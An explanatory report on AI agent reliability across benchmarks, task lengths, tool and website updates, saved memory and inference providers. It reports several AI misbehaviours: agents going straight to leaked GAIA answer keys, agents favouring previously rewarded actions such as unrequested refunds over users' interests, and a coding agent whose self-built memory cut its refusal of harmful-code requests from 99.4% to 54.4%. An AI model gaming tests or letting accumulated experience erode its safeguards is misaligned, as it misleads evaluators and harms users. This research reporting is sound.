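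OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is much more consistent on τ-bench (0.84) than on GAIA (0.61), according to Princeton's *Agent* page for the model. Its overall reliability ranks second of the 15 agents on τ-bench, according to Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, but eighth on GAIA. Gemini 3.1 Pro's consistency differs much less between the two, and Princeton's *Provider* page for Google lists it as 0.81 on τ-bench and 0.76 on GAIA. A shop that chose between these two models on their airline scores would pick GPT-5.5, but Gemini 3.1 Pro might be the better choice for supplier research.

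Two examples could be chance, but the tracker has enough data to check all 15 agents. Its main table averages the two benchmarks, and Princeton's *Benchmark* page for GAIA lists the GAIA scores separately, so each agent's τ-bench score can be found by subtraction, apart from rounding error. The correlation between the two sets of scores is 1 if they rise together in exact proportion and about 0 if they have no linear relation.

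| Measure | Correlation between benchmarks | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.86 | 0.63 to 0.95 |
| Calibration | 0.81 | 0.50 to 0.93 |
| Outcome consistency | 0.29 | −0.26 to 0.70 |
| Discrimination | 0.04 | −0.48 to 0.54 |
| Robustness to rewording | −0.08 | −0.57 to 0.45 |

An agent's accuracy on airline tasks predicted its accuracy on web questions well, and its calibration on the first predicted its calibration on the second well too. Outcome consistency on one benchmark poorly predicted outcome consistency on the other, and discrimination and robustness to rewording showed no such relationship between the two.

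The high correlations are partly due to the wide range of models, from small ones of early 2024 to leading ones of 2026. Current models are closer together, so accuracy might predict less well among them too.

Noise could also hide a real link between consistency on the two benchmarks. With only 26 airline tasks, luck has a large effect on consistency scores, and it affects each benchmark independently. The newest models may also have had fewer runs than the protocol called for. GPT-5.5's accuracy on τ-bench is 79.5%, which matches 62 successes in 78 runs (three per task) but no whole number of successes in 130 runs (five per task). With three runs per task, its outcome score of 0.829 means all three agreed on 21 of the 26 tasks, and agreement on one more task would have raised the score by 0.034. Consistency might therefore carry over better than these figures suggest, but they give the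 shop no good reason to rely on it.

The team lists further limits. The two benchmarks cover only a small part of the work that agents do, and another scaffold could produce a different reliability profile. Because the temperature was set to zero, the results may overstate how consistent agents would be at settings chosen for the best accuracy. A language model judged the safety results, which adds reliability problems of its own.

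The newest models on the tracker (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash) are all noticeably more accurate than earlier models, but Princeton reports that GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 are no more reliable than their predecessors on GAIA.

### Errors in the benchmarks

An apparent difference between task families can come partly from mistakes in the tests. The airline half of τ-bench originally had 50 tasks, but the Princeton team used only 26 because other researchers had found faults in the other 24. According to Princeton's *Benchmark* page for the 26 verified tasks, some answer keys named the wrong passenger or required the agent to make cancellations that the airline's written policy forbids. Other tasks were ambiguous or requested actions that were impossible because the dates had passed.

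The tracker also has results for the full set of 50 original tasks, on Princeton's *Benchmark* page for that set. The table below compares GPT-5.2's results on the two sets at its highest reasoning setting, using Princeton's *GPT-5.2 (xhigh) on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.2 (xhigh) on τ-bench (airline, original)*. It also gives the average for the 13 agents on each list.

| Measure | GPT-5.2, original 50 | GPT-5.2, verified 26 | Average, original 50 | Average, verified 26 |
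|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 51.6% | 67.7% | 44.4% | 62.0% |
| Calibration | 0.68 | 0.81 | 0.54 | 0.68 |
| Discrimination | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| Tasks with the same result in every run | 44% | 54% | 52% | 52% |
| Robustness | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

(The fourth row is the outcome-consistency score under the team's original formula. That formula contained a mistake that gave 0 to every task whose runs were not unanimous, so its scores are simply the share of unanimous tasks. They are not comparable with the corrected scores for the newest models.)

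Removing the faulty tasks raised average accuracy by almost 18 points and made agents look much better calibrated. An agent that solves a task correctly and reports high confidence looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong.

Removing the faulty tasks did not change average consistency. A wrong answer key can make an agent fail every time, which counts as perfect consistency, so faulty tasks can raise the score as well as lower it. GPT-5.2's consistency rose after the removal, but other agents' fell. A faulty benchmark can therefore badly distort some parts of a reliability profile and leave others unaffected. The variance estimates for τ-bench Airline in the leaderboard analysis also come from a 50-task version.

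In GAIA, the team found three ways an agent could discover the answers. The correct answer was in a file the agent could access, folder names revealed which benchmark it was taking, and several websites hosted copies of the answer key, which agents often went straight to. The team fixed all three problems. It also added a software component whose absence had made agents fail every task involving an Excel spreadsheet. Those failures would also have counted as consistent behaviour.

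### Longer tasks and document work

Task families also differ in how quickly performance falls as the work gets longer. In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) built 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing. They sorted the tasks into four bands by how long a person would need, with 33 tasks per band in each domain. Ten models with downloadable weights attempted every task three times in each of two scaffolds, producing 23,392 completed runs.

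With the simpler scaffold, the average success rate fell from 76.3% on tasks of up to five minutes to 52.1% on tasks of two hours or more. Results differed greatly between domains. The next table uses a partial-credit score, the share of a task's steps that the agent completed, weighted by importance. In one software task, finding the cause of a slow database query earned 0.25 and fixing it earned 0.35.

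| Domain | Up to 5 minutes | 5–30 minutes | 30–120 minutes | 2 hours or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| Web research | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| Document processing | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.71 |

On the shortest tasks, agents did best at software and worst at documents. On the longest, the order was reversed.

Khanal and colleagues attribute the flat line for documents to the number of steps an agent needs. A document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may require only four to eight tool calls, because the person spends much of that time reading. A software task that takes a person just as long requires 15 to 25 calls, and each call is another chance for error. This explanation is plausible, and it suggests that an organization should count an agent's steps when judging whether a new job is longer than the tested ones. However,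 the step counts are estimates, and Khanal and colleagues do not sort tasks by step count in their main results to check whether the difference between domains disappears.

The order of the models changed with the domain as well. The table shows success rates on tasks of 30 minutes or more.

| Model | Document processing | Web research | Software engineering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 83.8% | 79.3% | 82.3% |
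| GLM-4.5 Air | 90.9% | 50.0% | 77.3% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 64.6% | 45.5% | 69.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 53.5% | 68.2% | 12.1% |

Llama 3.3 did very poorly on long software tasks but beat Mistral Small and GLM-4.5 Air at web research. All four models ran in the same scaffold here, so a change of scaffold cannot explain the reversal, though it might in the Princeton comparison. Kimi K2.5 did about equally well in all three domains, so performance does not always differ greatly between task families.

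Success on short tasks did not always predict success on long ones. Llama 3.3 and Qwen3 30B had almost the same success rate on the shortest tasks, at 74.7% and 75.8%. On the longest tasks, Llama succeeded 54.5% of the time and Qwen 34.3%.

Khanal and colleagues also conclude that performance falls faster as tasks get longer than it would if each step carried the same independent risk of failure. Under that assumption, the success rate on a task four times as long should equal the short-task rate raised to the fourth power. On tasks of 30 to 120 minutes, Qwen3 30B did worse than this, with 22.2% against a predicted 33.0%, but eight of the ten models did better than predicted. The evidence for the conclusion is stronger on tasks of five to 30 minutes, where six of the ten fell short of the prediction for a task twice as long.

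The proposed explanation for the faster decline is that one error tends to lead to others. That probably happens, but it would not by itself make the decline faster. For a given average number of errors, clustering the errors in fewer runs leaves more runs with none, which would make the decline slower.

Khanal and colleagues also compare the variance in results on long tasks with the variance on short ones, and they treat a high ratio as a sign of capability. The ratio was 2.49 for DeepSeek V3, one of the strongest models in the study, and 0.26 for Llama 3.1 8B, the weakest. Most of this difference follows from the models' success rates. The variance of a pass-or-fail result is p(1 − p), where p is the success rate, and it is largest when p is 50%. DeepSeek's success rate fell from 93.3% on short tasks to 83.2% on long ones, closer to 50%, which alone gives a ratio of about 2.2. Llama's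 fell from 18.2% to 4.9%, further from 50%, which gives about 0.3. The ratio therefore adds little to the success rates, and it does not show whether an agent gets the same result each time it repeats a long task. *Beyond pass@1* defines pass^k and uses three runs of every task, but its main results are average success rates and partial credit.

The second scaffold let agents keep notes during a task. It did not raise any model's partial-credit score on tasks of 30 minutes or more, and it lowered Kimi K2.5's from 0.85 to 0.71. Khanal and colleagues blame the extra steps and the growing block of notes the model had to reread at every turn.

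In an earlier trial run, three models on free accounts reached their daily limits after finishing the short tasks but before starting the long ones. Missing the long tasks inflated their average success rates by up to 15%. Khanal and colleagues replaced those models with paid versions for the main study. They did not test closed models from companies such as OpenAI or Anthropic, which they expect to be more reliable, so the rates of decline may not apply to the agents that many businesses use.

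The difference between human time and agent steps also affects a well-known measure of AI progress. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, estimates the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. Khanal and colleagues report that this length doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2024. The estimate measures success on single attempts, so it does not reflect how consistent a model is between runs. In the 396-task study, a limit estimated from software work would also have badly understated the length of document tasks that the same models could handle.

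## Experiments that change the tools, the website or the agent's memory

Comparisons between task families usually change several things at once, because new tasks come with new tools and often a new scaffold. An experiment can instead keep the model and the tasks the same and change one thing, such as a tool's fields, a website's layout or the agent's memory. If the results differ by more than chance would explain, the experimenters can attribute the difference to that change.

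### How an update breaks a working sequence

Suppose the shop's agent handles a refund in March by opening the order page, clicking "Refund", calling a refund function with the order number and telling the customer the amount. A platform update, which is a change to the websites, tools, data formats or product software that an agent uses, can interrupt this sequence at any step.

The simplest case is a renamed field. If the tool's owner changes order_id to order_reference, the software rejects a call with the old name before any refund happens, because the call no longer matches the tool's schema (its formal list of fields). One experiment in *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents* (2026) renames a tool from Go to NavigateTo and its field from "receptacle" to "destination". An agent that sends the old call gets an invalid-format error, even though the call describes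 the same action.

Moving a button can break software that finds it with a stored selector, which is a description of where the button sits in the page's code. The selector may no longer match anything, and the click times out. *Beyond LLM-based test automation* (2026) describes a typical repair, in which the software deletes the old selector, searches the page again for that one button and retries. If the search finds nothing, the software marks the step as failed. According to research cited in *SkillShift-Bench* (2026), recorded web scripts break mostly because of changed selectors and reorganized pages, and less often because a site has removed a function.

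A new login step is harder for an agent to handle. If the order page opens a form that asks for a code sent to a phone, the agent's next click, meant for the order page, lands on the form. The agent can notice the form by rereading the page, but it can't finish the task without access to the phone.

The damage from an update depends on how much of the sequence of steps the agent has stored. A recorded script repeats the old steps exactly, while a language model normally reads the current page or tool list before each step and can often adapt. It also helps if the update causes a visible error. If a refund function starts to expect cents instead of dollars, the old call still runs without an error but refunds the wrong amount. *Accepted but Wrong* (2026) cites an experiment in which agents flagged plausible wrong values far less often than explicit errors.

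### Changed tools

*Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift* (Chattopadhyay, Halder and Roy, 2026) measured how Qwen3.5-9B, a small model with downloadable weights, was affected by small interface changes that did not alter what the tools did. The model had to turn each of 300 conversations into one correct tool call.

| Change | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
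| Outdated examples or marketing text in the description | 76.0% | 74.7% |
| Renamed or reordered fields | 76.7% | 76.0% |
| One extra tool with a similar description | 75.7% | 71.0% |
| All three | 76.3% | 71.3% |

The four runs in the "before" column are of the same unchanged test, and their scores differ by up to a point. The losses from new descriptions and renamed fields are about that size, so they could be noise. Adding an extra tool lowered scores more, but every conversation originally had only one tool, so the second introduced a choice. That might matter less to an agent that already picks from 15. GPT-4o-mini lost only 2.5 points, from 86.5% to 84.0%, on a different set of 200 requests with harsher changes.

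Chattopadhyay and colleagues also tried a repair program that checks each call against the current schema and sends the specific errors back to the model. It raised Qwen3.5-9B's score on the changed tools from 71.7% to 81.3%. That is higher than the model's score before the change, because the program also fixed unrelated mistakes. A plain retry added about one point. The repair worked well because 20 of the 22 failures that the changes introduced were invalid or incomplete calls. A schema check would not catch a valid call that refunds the wrong order.

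Longer tasks give a changed tool more chances to disrupt the work. *MCPEvol-Bench* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used 123 servers, which are programs that each offer a group of tools. The servers follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools. Each of the 201 tasks needed about four tool calls. Claude Opus 4.5 rewrote the servers in five rounds, making one type of change per round, and automatic tests checked that the tools still worked. Another language model graded how well each agent completed the tasks, from 1 to 10.

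| Model | Original tools | After three rounds | After five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 7.23 | 6.74 | 6.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.22 | 6.61 | 6.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.15 | 6.93 | 6.77 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 5.05 | 5.19 | 5.16 |

The first three models were almost tied on the original tools, so those scores didn't indicate that Opus would hold up best when the tools changed. Adding tools again lowered scores the most, by 0.96 points. New descriptions lowered them by 0.81 points, far more than in the single-call experiment, and removing a tool lowered them by only 0.13.

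One of the tasks suggests why a tool's description can matter so much. An agent had to find morning trains from Beijing to Shanghai. With the original tools, it searched by city name and got all the trains between the two cities. The updated description mentioned that another tool could look up station codes. The agent looked up the codes, searched for trains between just one station in each city, and missed the rest. Its score fell from a perfect 10 to 5. The agent failed because it followed the new description, whereas a recorded script would probably have kept working, since the rewrites were meant to keep old calls working.

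The overall decline may be partly due to how Liu and colleagues chose the tasks. They generated the tasks from the original tools and checked them with trial runs, so the tasks fitted those tools especially well. They also ran 86 tasks on real older versions of the servers, and GPT-5.4 scored 6.63 on those versions and 7.56 on the current ones. An agent used throughout those updates would therefore have improved. This is better evidence that a score depends on the tool version than that updates make agents worse, though Liu and colleagues treat it as confirmation that real changes cause the same problem as simulated ones.

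### Changed websites and apps

For *TimeWarp*, Ishmam and Marino (2026) built an encyclopedia, a news site and a shop, each in six versions that imitate web design from different eras. The content and tasks stayed the same, so only the interface could explain a difference between versions. When Qwen-3 VL 8B read the page's code, its success rate ranged from 20.4% to 27.8% across the six versions. When it saw screenshots with numbered labels on the page elements, its success rate ranged from 2.6% to 21.4%. People succeeded 97.1% of the time on every version. Newer designs were not consistently harder, and with labelled screenshots the model did best on the fourth version.

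Training on one version made agents more fragile. The table shows Qwen-3 4B's success rates before training and after two kinds of training on recorded solutions.

| Training | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 | Version 4 | Version 5 | Version 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.0% | 18.4% | 19.4% | 20.7% | 18.8% | 23.0% |
| Version 1 only | 23.0% | 19.1% | 16.5% | 15.2% | 9.7% | 12.9% |
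| Versions 1 to 5 | 31.7% | 30.4% | 31.7% | 31.3% | 31.0% | 29.7% |

Training on version 1 barely helped on that version and roughly halved success on version 5. Training on five versions helped even on the unseen sixth, but that agent also had about five times as much training data. All the agents were small open models that failed most tasks, so the sizes of these effects may not apply to leading agents.

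*StressWeb* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested stronger models on 149 tasks across ten artificial websites. Each task has several checkpoints, such as reaching the right page or filling in a form correctly. The table gives the percentage of checkpoints that agents passed.

| Website | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 55.5% | 55.0% | 61.4% |
| Moved, rotated or resized elements | 49.1% | 41.6% | 54.8% |
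| Clutter and decoys in the page's code | 49.6% | 51.5% | 57.9% |
| Actions that fail at random | 45.5% | 47.7% | 54.0% |
| Pop-up windows | 39.8% | 42.3% | 50.3% |
| Double click needed, with a notice | 29.0% | 39.0% | 38.3% |
| Double click needed, without a notice | 23.4% | 28.9% | 33.7% |

People passed every checkpoint in every condition. The pop-ups, which an agent must deal with before it can continue, most closely resemble a new login step. The unannounced double click reduced performance the most, probably because a single click still selected the button and so seemed to have some effect. GPT-5.2 used an average of 95.7 steps in that condition, and Bai and colleagues stopped each run at 100, so many runs probably ended before the agent had worked out the new rule.

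Few real online shops rotate their text or require a double click without saying so. By contrast, the Princeton team's mild format changes had little effect on most models. The size of the loss therefore depends heavily on which changes the researchers chose, and none of the figures is an estimate of how much an ordinary update would reduce performance.

Real updates may do less harm. *MobileBench-OL* (2026), a benchmark with 80 Chinese mobile apps, reports that agents' performance changed by no more than 5% when the tests were repeated two months later on the latest versions of the apps. *TransBench* (2025), which covers different apps and intervals, reports significant differences between old and new versions in 74.6% of its Android screenshots, and a closer look at 20 pairs found that only 29.6% of the elements were unchanged. *Benchmarking Real-Time Question Answering via Executable Code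 Workflows* (2026) uses stored programs to fetch current answers from websites. About 5% of them needed repair during the evaluation because a site had changed, and a repair agent fixed all the observed cases.

Updates to live websites can also break the test as well as the agent. *An Illusion of Progress?* (2025), the paper that introduced Online-Mind2Web, reports that 47% of the tasks it checked from earlier work were invalid or had outdated reference solutions. *RMSWeb* (2026) left out 55 of the 643 tasks in WebVoyager, another live-web benchmark, because changing the dates could not fix them. Evaluators also differ in how they handle such tasks. According to *Emergence WebVoyager* (2026), one company changed a search for a five-star cookie recipe into a search for one with at least 4.5 stars, which is much easier. Scores obtained months apart on the same benchmark may therefore come from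 different versions of the test.

Researchers can separate these causes. *PersonaTrail* (2026) first replays a recorded solution on the current site. If fewer than three replays succeed, a capable model attempts the task with the exact target spelled out. If the model succeeds, the task is still possible and only the recorded solution has stopped working. To isolate changes in web content, *EverydayBench* (2026) keeps the agents' answers to 77 tasks fixed and grades them again after 20 and 30 days, so any change in the score must come from the web or the grading.

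### Records that change during a task

Data can also change while an agent is working, even if the layout stays the same. *EnvOS* (Kadu, Gopal and colleagues, 2026) tested this in two simulated office workflows. In the first, an agent books a clinic appointment, and the location of a session changes after the agent has seen it. In the second, an agent approves insurance claims, and the policy's payment limit changes after it has opened the policy page. The correct payment is the claim minus the deductible, up to the current limit. For example, if the claim is $1,200, the deductible is $200 and the limit drops from $900 to $700, an agent that relies on the old limit will approve $200 too much.

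The record changed in all the main conditions. Kadu and colleagues varied only what the agent saw just before its final action: nothing extra, a reminder with a link to the original record (in the clinic workflow only), or the current information. Each case ran once in every condition.

| Workflow and model | Nothing extra | Reminder and link | Current information shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic, Claude Opus 5 | 0 of 16 | 2 of 16 | 15 of 16 |
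| Insurance, Claude Opus 5 | 10 of 10 | Not tested | 10 of 10 |
| Insurance, Claude Sonnet 5 | 1 of 10 | Not tested | 9 of 10 |
| Insurance, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 10 | Not tested | 5 of 10 |

In the clinic workflow, 13 cases succeeded with the current location but failed with the reminder, and none did the reverse. This difference is still significant after correcting for all 12 tests in the paper (p = 0.003). Sonnet's improvement was significant in the planned test (p = 0.008) but not after the same correction (p = 0.08). Gemini's was not significant in its own test (p = 0.06).

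Without help, Opus handled every insurance claim correctly but failed every clinic booking. It reopened the policy in all ten unaided insurance runs but followed the reminder's link in only one of 16 clinic runs. The instructions probably explain some of this difference, because the insurance task refers to the policy in force at the time of approval and the clinic task has no similar phrase. A shop therefore could not assume that an agent that rechecks prices will also recheck stock.

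Before any agent runs, the EnvOS software checks that the record will change once and at the right moment, that the task will still be solvable, and that the grader can distinguish right outcomes from wrong ones. These checks matter because a fault in the test can be mistaken for a fault in the agent. Kadu and colleagues found 11 defects during development, seven of which had already affected graded runs. The final system still accepted as clean 12 of 39 corrupted run records that another AI agent had designed to test it.

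The experiment measures how much showing the agent current information helps. It does not measure how much harm the change to the record caused, because the record changed in all the main conditions. A few control runs with an irrelevant change or no change succeeded, but there were too few to estimate that harm. Showing the information also saved the agent some steps, which matters because agents were limited to 48 actions in the clinic workflow and 40 in the insurance one. The table is not a fair ranking of models because the Gemini and Claude models received screenshots in different ways.

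### What an agent keeps between sessions

In the EnvOS experiment, the outdated information lasts only as long as the session. Other problems can also build up during a long session, as the model's context (the text it can read at once) fills with old messages and tool results, and early mistakes affect later steps. A new session starts with an empty context, so these problems disappear unless the agent has saved something.

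Agents can save several kinds of material. A customer-service agent might store past requests and what it did about them, or notes about particular customers. It might edit its own instructions, such as by adding a rule to offer an exchange before a refund. It might also save skills, which are recorded procedures, or write small programs that it later uses as tools. Some systems also retrain the model on material the agent has produced, so the model itself differs from the one in the original test.

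To distinguish a decline within a session from a lasting change, a tester can run the same tasks in a fresh session with the agent's memory intact, and then again with the memory reset to its original state. If performance recovers in the first run, the long session caused the decline, and if it recovers only in the second, the memory did. *SKILL.nb* (2026) describes a test that isolates saved workflows by resetting the conversation, the browser and the website for every task. The test also discards anything the agent saves during the tasks on later software versions, so that one test task cannot influence the next.

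### How a stored mistake spreads

In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied agents that save past tasks and use them as examples. One agent writes code to answer questions about hospital records. An invented case shows how a mistake could spread through its memory.

1. A doctor asks how many patients received a certain drug. The agent's code counts prescriptions instead of patients, so the answer is too high.
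2. The system saves the question and the faulty code.
3. Another doctor asks the same question about a different drug. The system finds the four most similar questions in memory and gives them to the model as examples, along with their code. The faulty code is one of them.
4. The model copies it and counts prescriptions again.
5. The system saves this answer too, so the next similar question can bring up two faulty examples.

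The more closely a new task resembles one stored in the agent's memory, the more closely the agent's output resembles the stored output. Xiong and colleagues call this tendency experience-following. It is useful if the stored output was right.

They tested it with the hospital agent (2,392 tasks), a driving agent (2,000 tasks) and an agent that identifies network attacks (1,200 tasks), all using GPT-4o-mini. Each agent started with 100 to 180 examples in memory. Only the rule for saving new results differed. The table shows average success rates.

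| What the agent saves | Hospital records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Every result | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Results that a language model approves | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Results that match the known answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

Saving everything made two of the three agents worse than saving nothing. Saving only correct results improved all three and more than doubled the hospital agent's success rate. Saving only results that a language model approved helped greatly with hospital records but lowered the driving agent's success rate. The researchers saw similar trends with larger models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.

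To check whether agents were copying errors, Xiong and colleagues repeated the driving test with the same retrieved examples but replaced the agent's stored outputs with correct ones. The agent performed better with the corrected examples. When it saved everything, the gap widened during the run, as expected if errors were accumulating.

Deleting bad memories can help too, but only if the system can recognize them. When the researchers used the known answers to identify and remove examples that had led to poor results, the hospital agent's score rose from 38.9% to 42.7%. When a language model made those judgements, the network agent's score fell from 60.7% to 53.1%. The shop would have the same difficulty, since it seldom has a correct answer to compare with each conversation. Customer ratings are easier to collect, but a customer may be happy with a refund that breaks the shop's policy.

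### Experience that changes an agent's judgement

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes such ratings as one of several risks. The researchers wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each case gave the agent a history of past actions with feedback, followed by a new request. For example, if refunds had earned good ratings, an agent might offer one to a customer who had not asked for it. Leading models such as GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro favoured what had worked before over the interests of the user or the business in more than 60% of cases. Because the histories were written by hand, the result shows what a misleading memory can do but gives little idea of how often real use would produce one.

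In another of their experiments, a coding agent based on Qwen3-Coder-480B built its own memory by working on software repairs for three rounds and summarizing useful strategies. The researchers then tested it with requests for harmful code, with and without those strategies in its prompt. The model's weights stayed the same throughout, but adding the strategies lowered its refusal rate from 99.4% to 54.4% and raised the rate of successful attacks from 0.6% to 20.6%.

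The drop is striking, especially since the strategies came from ordinary repair work. However, comparing an empty memory with a full one does not show what about the notes mattered. The strategies may have encouraged the agent to finish every task, or any long block of coding advice might have had the same effect. Testing with unrelated notes of the same length could help separate these explanations.

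Shao and colleagues found that agents built on models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 created and reused tools with potential security weaknesses in more than 76% of cases. A shop that tested only the original agent in March would not have tested any tools the agent created later.

Memory can also make platform updates more harmful. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) notes that stored examples of tool use become invalid when an interface changes, and that few systems check for this. Suppose the shop's agent has saved 200 successful refunds that use order_id, and the field is then renamed order_reference. The current description gives the new name, but every retrieved example contains the old one. Experience-following suggests that the agent would often copy the examples, so a rename that barely affects an agent without memory could cause many failures in one with saved examples.

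### Experience that helps

Accumulated experience can also help an agent cope with updates. *Beyond Static GUI Agent* (2026) presents MemoDroid, a memory system for agents that test mobile apps. The researchers ran it on five successive versions of a finance app, starting with an empty memory. Without MemoDroid, VisionDroid, an existing testing agent, reached 29% to 35% of the app's activities (roughly, its screens), with no steady trend across versions. With MemoDroid, coverage improved for every agent in the comparison as the versions progressed. The test used only one app, but it shows that knowledge from an old version can remain useful after a major redesign.

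Liu and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 a memory component after their five rounds of tool changes, and its score rose from 6.24 to 6.71, a gain equal to almost half of what it had lost. But they report the component's effect only on the changed tools, and it might have raised the score on the original tools just as much.

An agent can have many sessions with a user and still lack the information it needs. In *Ask Now, Use Later*, Wu, Zou and colleagues (2026) had eight agents help 20 simulated users with everyday tasks, over an average of 28 sessions per user. The agents could read the history of all their earlier sessions. Each user had preferences, such as avoiding crowded events, that they revealed only if the agent asked. The researchers then froze the history and gave the agents new tasks that depended on those preferences, this time without letting them ask the user questions.

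Agents that received the relevant preference directly did 62 to 77 percentage points better than the same agents with only their own history. Encouraging them to ask questions closed at most 15.5% of this gap. In most cases the agents lacked a preference because they had never asked about it, not because they had forgotten it. Wu and colleagues tested the agents only after all the learning sessions, so the experiment does not show whether performance rose or fell during those sessions.

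### What laboratory changes leave out

These experiments show that particular changes can affect an agent, but a forecast for September also depends on how often such changes happen. Liu and colleagues examined the version histories of 515 MCP servers and found that 32.5% of the original tools had changed by the latest version and another 22.1% had disappeared. They also checked 1,869 server addresses weekly, and the share that worked fell from 72.7% to 52.0% in 12 weeks. Many public MCP servers are probably small projects, so a large payment company's tools are likely to be more stable.

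Chattopadhyay and colleagues examined 11 official change notices from Stripe and Notion. Nine resembled the changes in their experiment, and the other two were bigger redesigns that the experiment did not cover. They chose the notices by hand, so the sample indicates that such changes are realistic but not how often they occur.

Several changes may also happen at the same time. In the single-call experiment, the three mild changes lowered performance by 5.0 points in combination and by a total of 6.7 points when tested separately, so they did not make each other worse. But they all affected the same tool interface. None of the experiments combined a new website, a new model version and a memory full of old procedures, which is what the shop might face in September. *Can Agents Work for Everyone?* (2026) notes that existing robustness studies mostly use artificial or temporary changes, with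 little coverage of lasting differences between users' apps, such as an account that contains years of orders.

The memory experiments cover many tasks but little time. A shop with 300 requests a day would handle as many tasks as the hospital agent's 2,392 in about eight days. Shao and colleagues also simulated 100 rounds of customer service, which might take place in one busy morning. Over several months, staff might correct the agent's notes, customers might learn which requests the agent grants easily, and records might become outdated for reasons no experimenter planned.

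It is also hard to hold the model fixed. Chattopadhyay and colleagues reached their models through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to other providers, and they warn that some variation in the results may come from those providers. Scores on their unchanged test varied by a point between runs, even at temperature zero.

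## How the same model differs between providers

Several companies often sell access to the same open-weight model, one whose trained weights anyone can download. If the shop tests its agent through one provider in March and moves to a cheaper one in September, the agent can behave differently even if the model's name and weights are the same. The same could happen if the original provider changes how it runs the model.

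### Arithmetic on a shared server

Even a single endpoint can give different answers to the same request at temperature zero, when the model should always choose the most probable next token (a word or part of a word). Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) explains why.

Computers round numbers as they calculate, so the order of additions can change a sum. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A server processes requests from many customers together in a batch, and the fastest order for the additions depends on the size of the batch. The shop's request can therefore produce slightly different probabilities when the server is busy than when it is quiet. If two tokens are almost tied, this can change which one the model outputs, and all the later text depends on that token.

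The same model can give different outputs for the same prompt because the number of other customers using the server varies unpredictably. A common explanation is that processor cores finish in an unpredictable order, but when researchers repeated one multiplication 1,000 times on the same chip, the result was identical every time.

They then asked Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. It produced 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as Queens, New York, and eight gave it as New York City. When the researchers kept the order of additions the same for every batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical. In a separate speed test on a smaller model, the fix increased the running time from 26 to 42 seconds.

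Both descriptions of Feynman's birthplace are correct, so a different text is not necessarily worse. The 80 texts also show random variation between runs. A lasting difference between endpoints would change how often each answer appears over many runs. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) separates the two by comparing average token probabilities, since the probabilities at one endpoint fluctuate around an average.

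### Reduced precision

Providers can also quantize a model, which means storing its weights less precisely. Developers often release models with 16 bits for each weight, and rounding to eight or four bits saves memory and can make the model faster.

*Token Arena* (2026) compared 19 endpoints for OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120B. Six had the label "Turbo" or "FP8", an eight-bit format. On average, these six scored 5.5 points lower than the full-precision endpoints on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, and 9.0 points lower on AIME-25, a harder mathematics competition. Turbo endpoints may differ in other ways, so lower precision might not explain the whole gap.

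Other evidence suggests that the effect is often small or hard to measure. *Twice as Fast, Until It Isn't* (2026) reviewed published results for seven medium-sized open models and found that many of the reported accuracy losses were smaller than the benchmarks' sampling noise. The effect may also not grow steadily with the amount of rounding. In *HindsightBench* (2026), a behavioural measure for Qwen3.6-27B was about the same at four bits as at eight, but part of it differed at 16 bits.

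### Templates and tool-call parsing

A model receives its instructions, tool descriptions and conversation as one long text. A chat template defines how that text is assembled, including the markers that separate the speakers. A program called a parser then finds any tool calls in the model's reply. A mistake in the template or the parser can make a capable model appear to malfunction.

vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes such a case with Kimi K2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. On about 4,000 test requests, Moonshot's own service produced 1,286 valid tool calls. When an engineer ran the model on the vLLM engine, it produced 218.

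The main cause of Kimi's failed tool calls was a setting that vLLM silently dropped. Without that setting, the prompt lacked the marker that opens the model's turn, so the model often continued the conversation as plain text instead of calling a tool. vLLM also converted empty messages into a list, which Kimi's template then printed into the prompt as a fragment of code. The third problem was that vLLM's parser discarded calls with the wrong label. Kimi is supposed to label a call in the form "functions.search:2", but it sometimes wrote "search:2" after seeing similar labels earlier in the conversation. Moonshot's service corrects these earlier labels before the model sees them.

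After Moonshot fixed the template, valid calls rose to 1,007 of 1,325 attempts. Some of the remaining failures were calls to tools the request had not offered. Moonshot's service prevents these by restricting the model's output to the available tools, which vLLM did not do at the time. More generally, Zhu and colleagues note that one configuration may accept an attempted action that another rejects or retries.

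### Limits, defaults and hidden instructions

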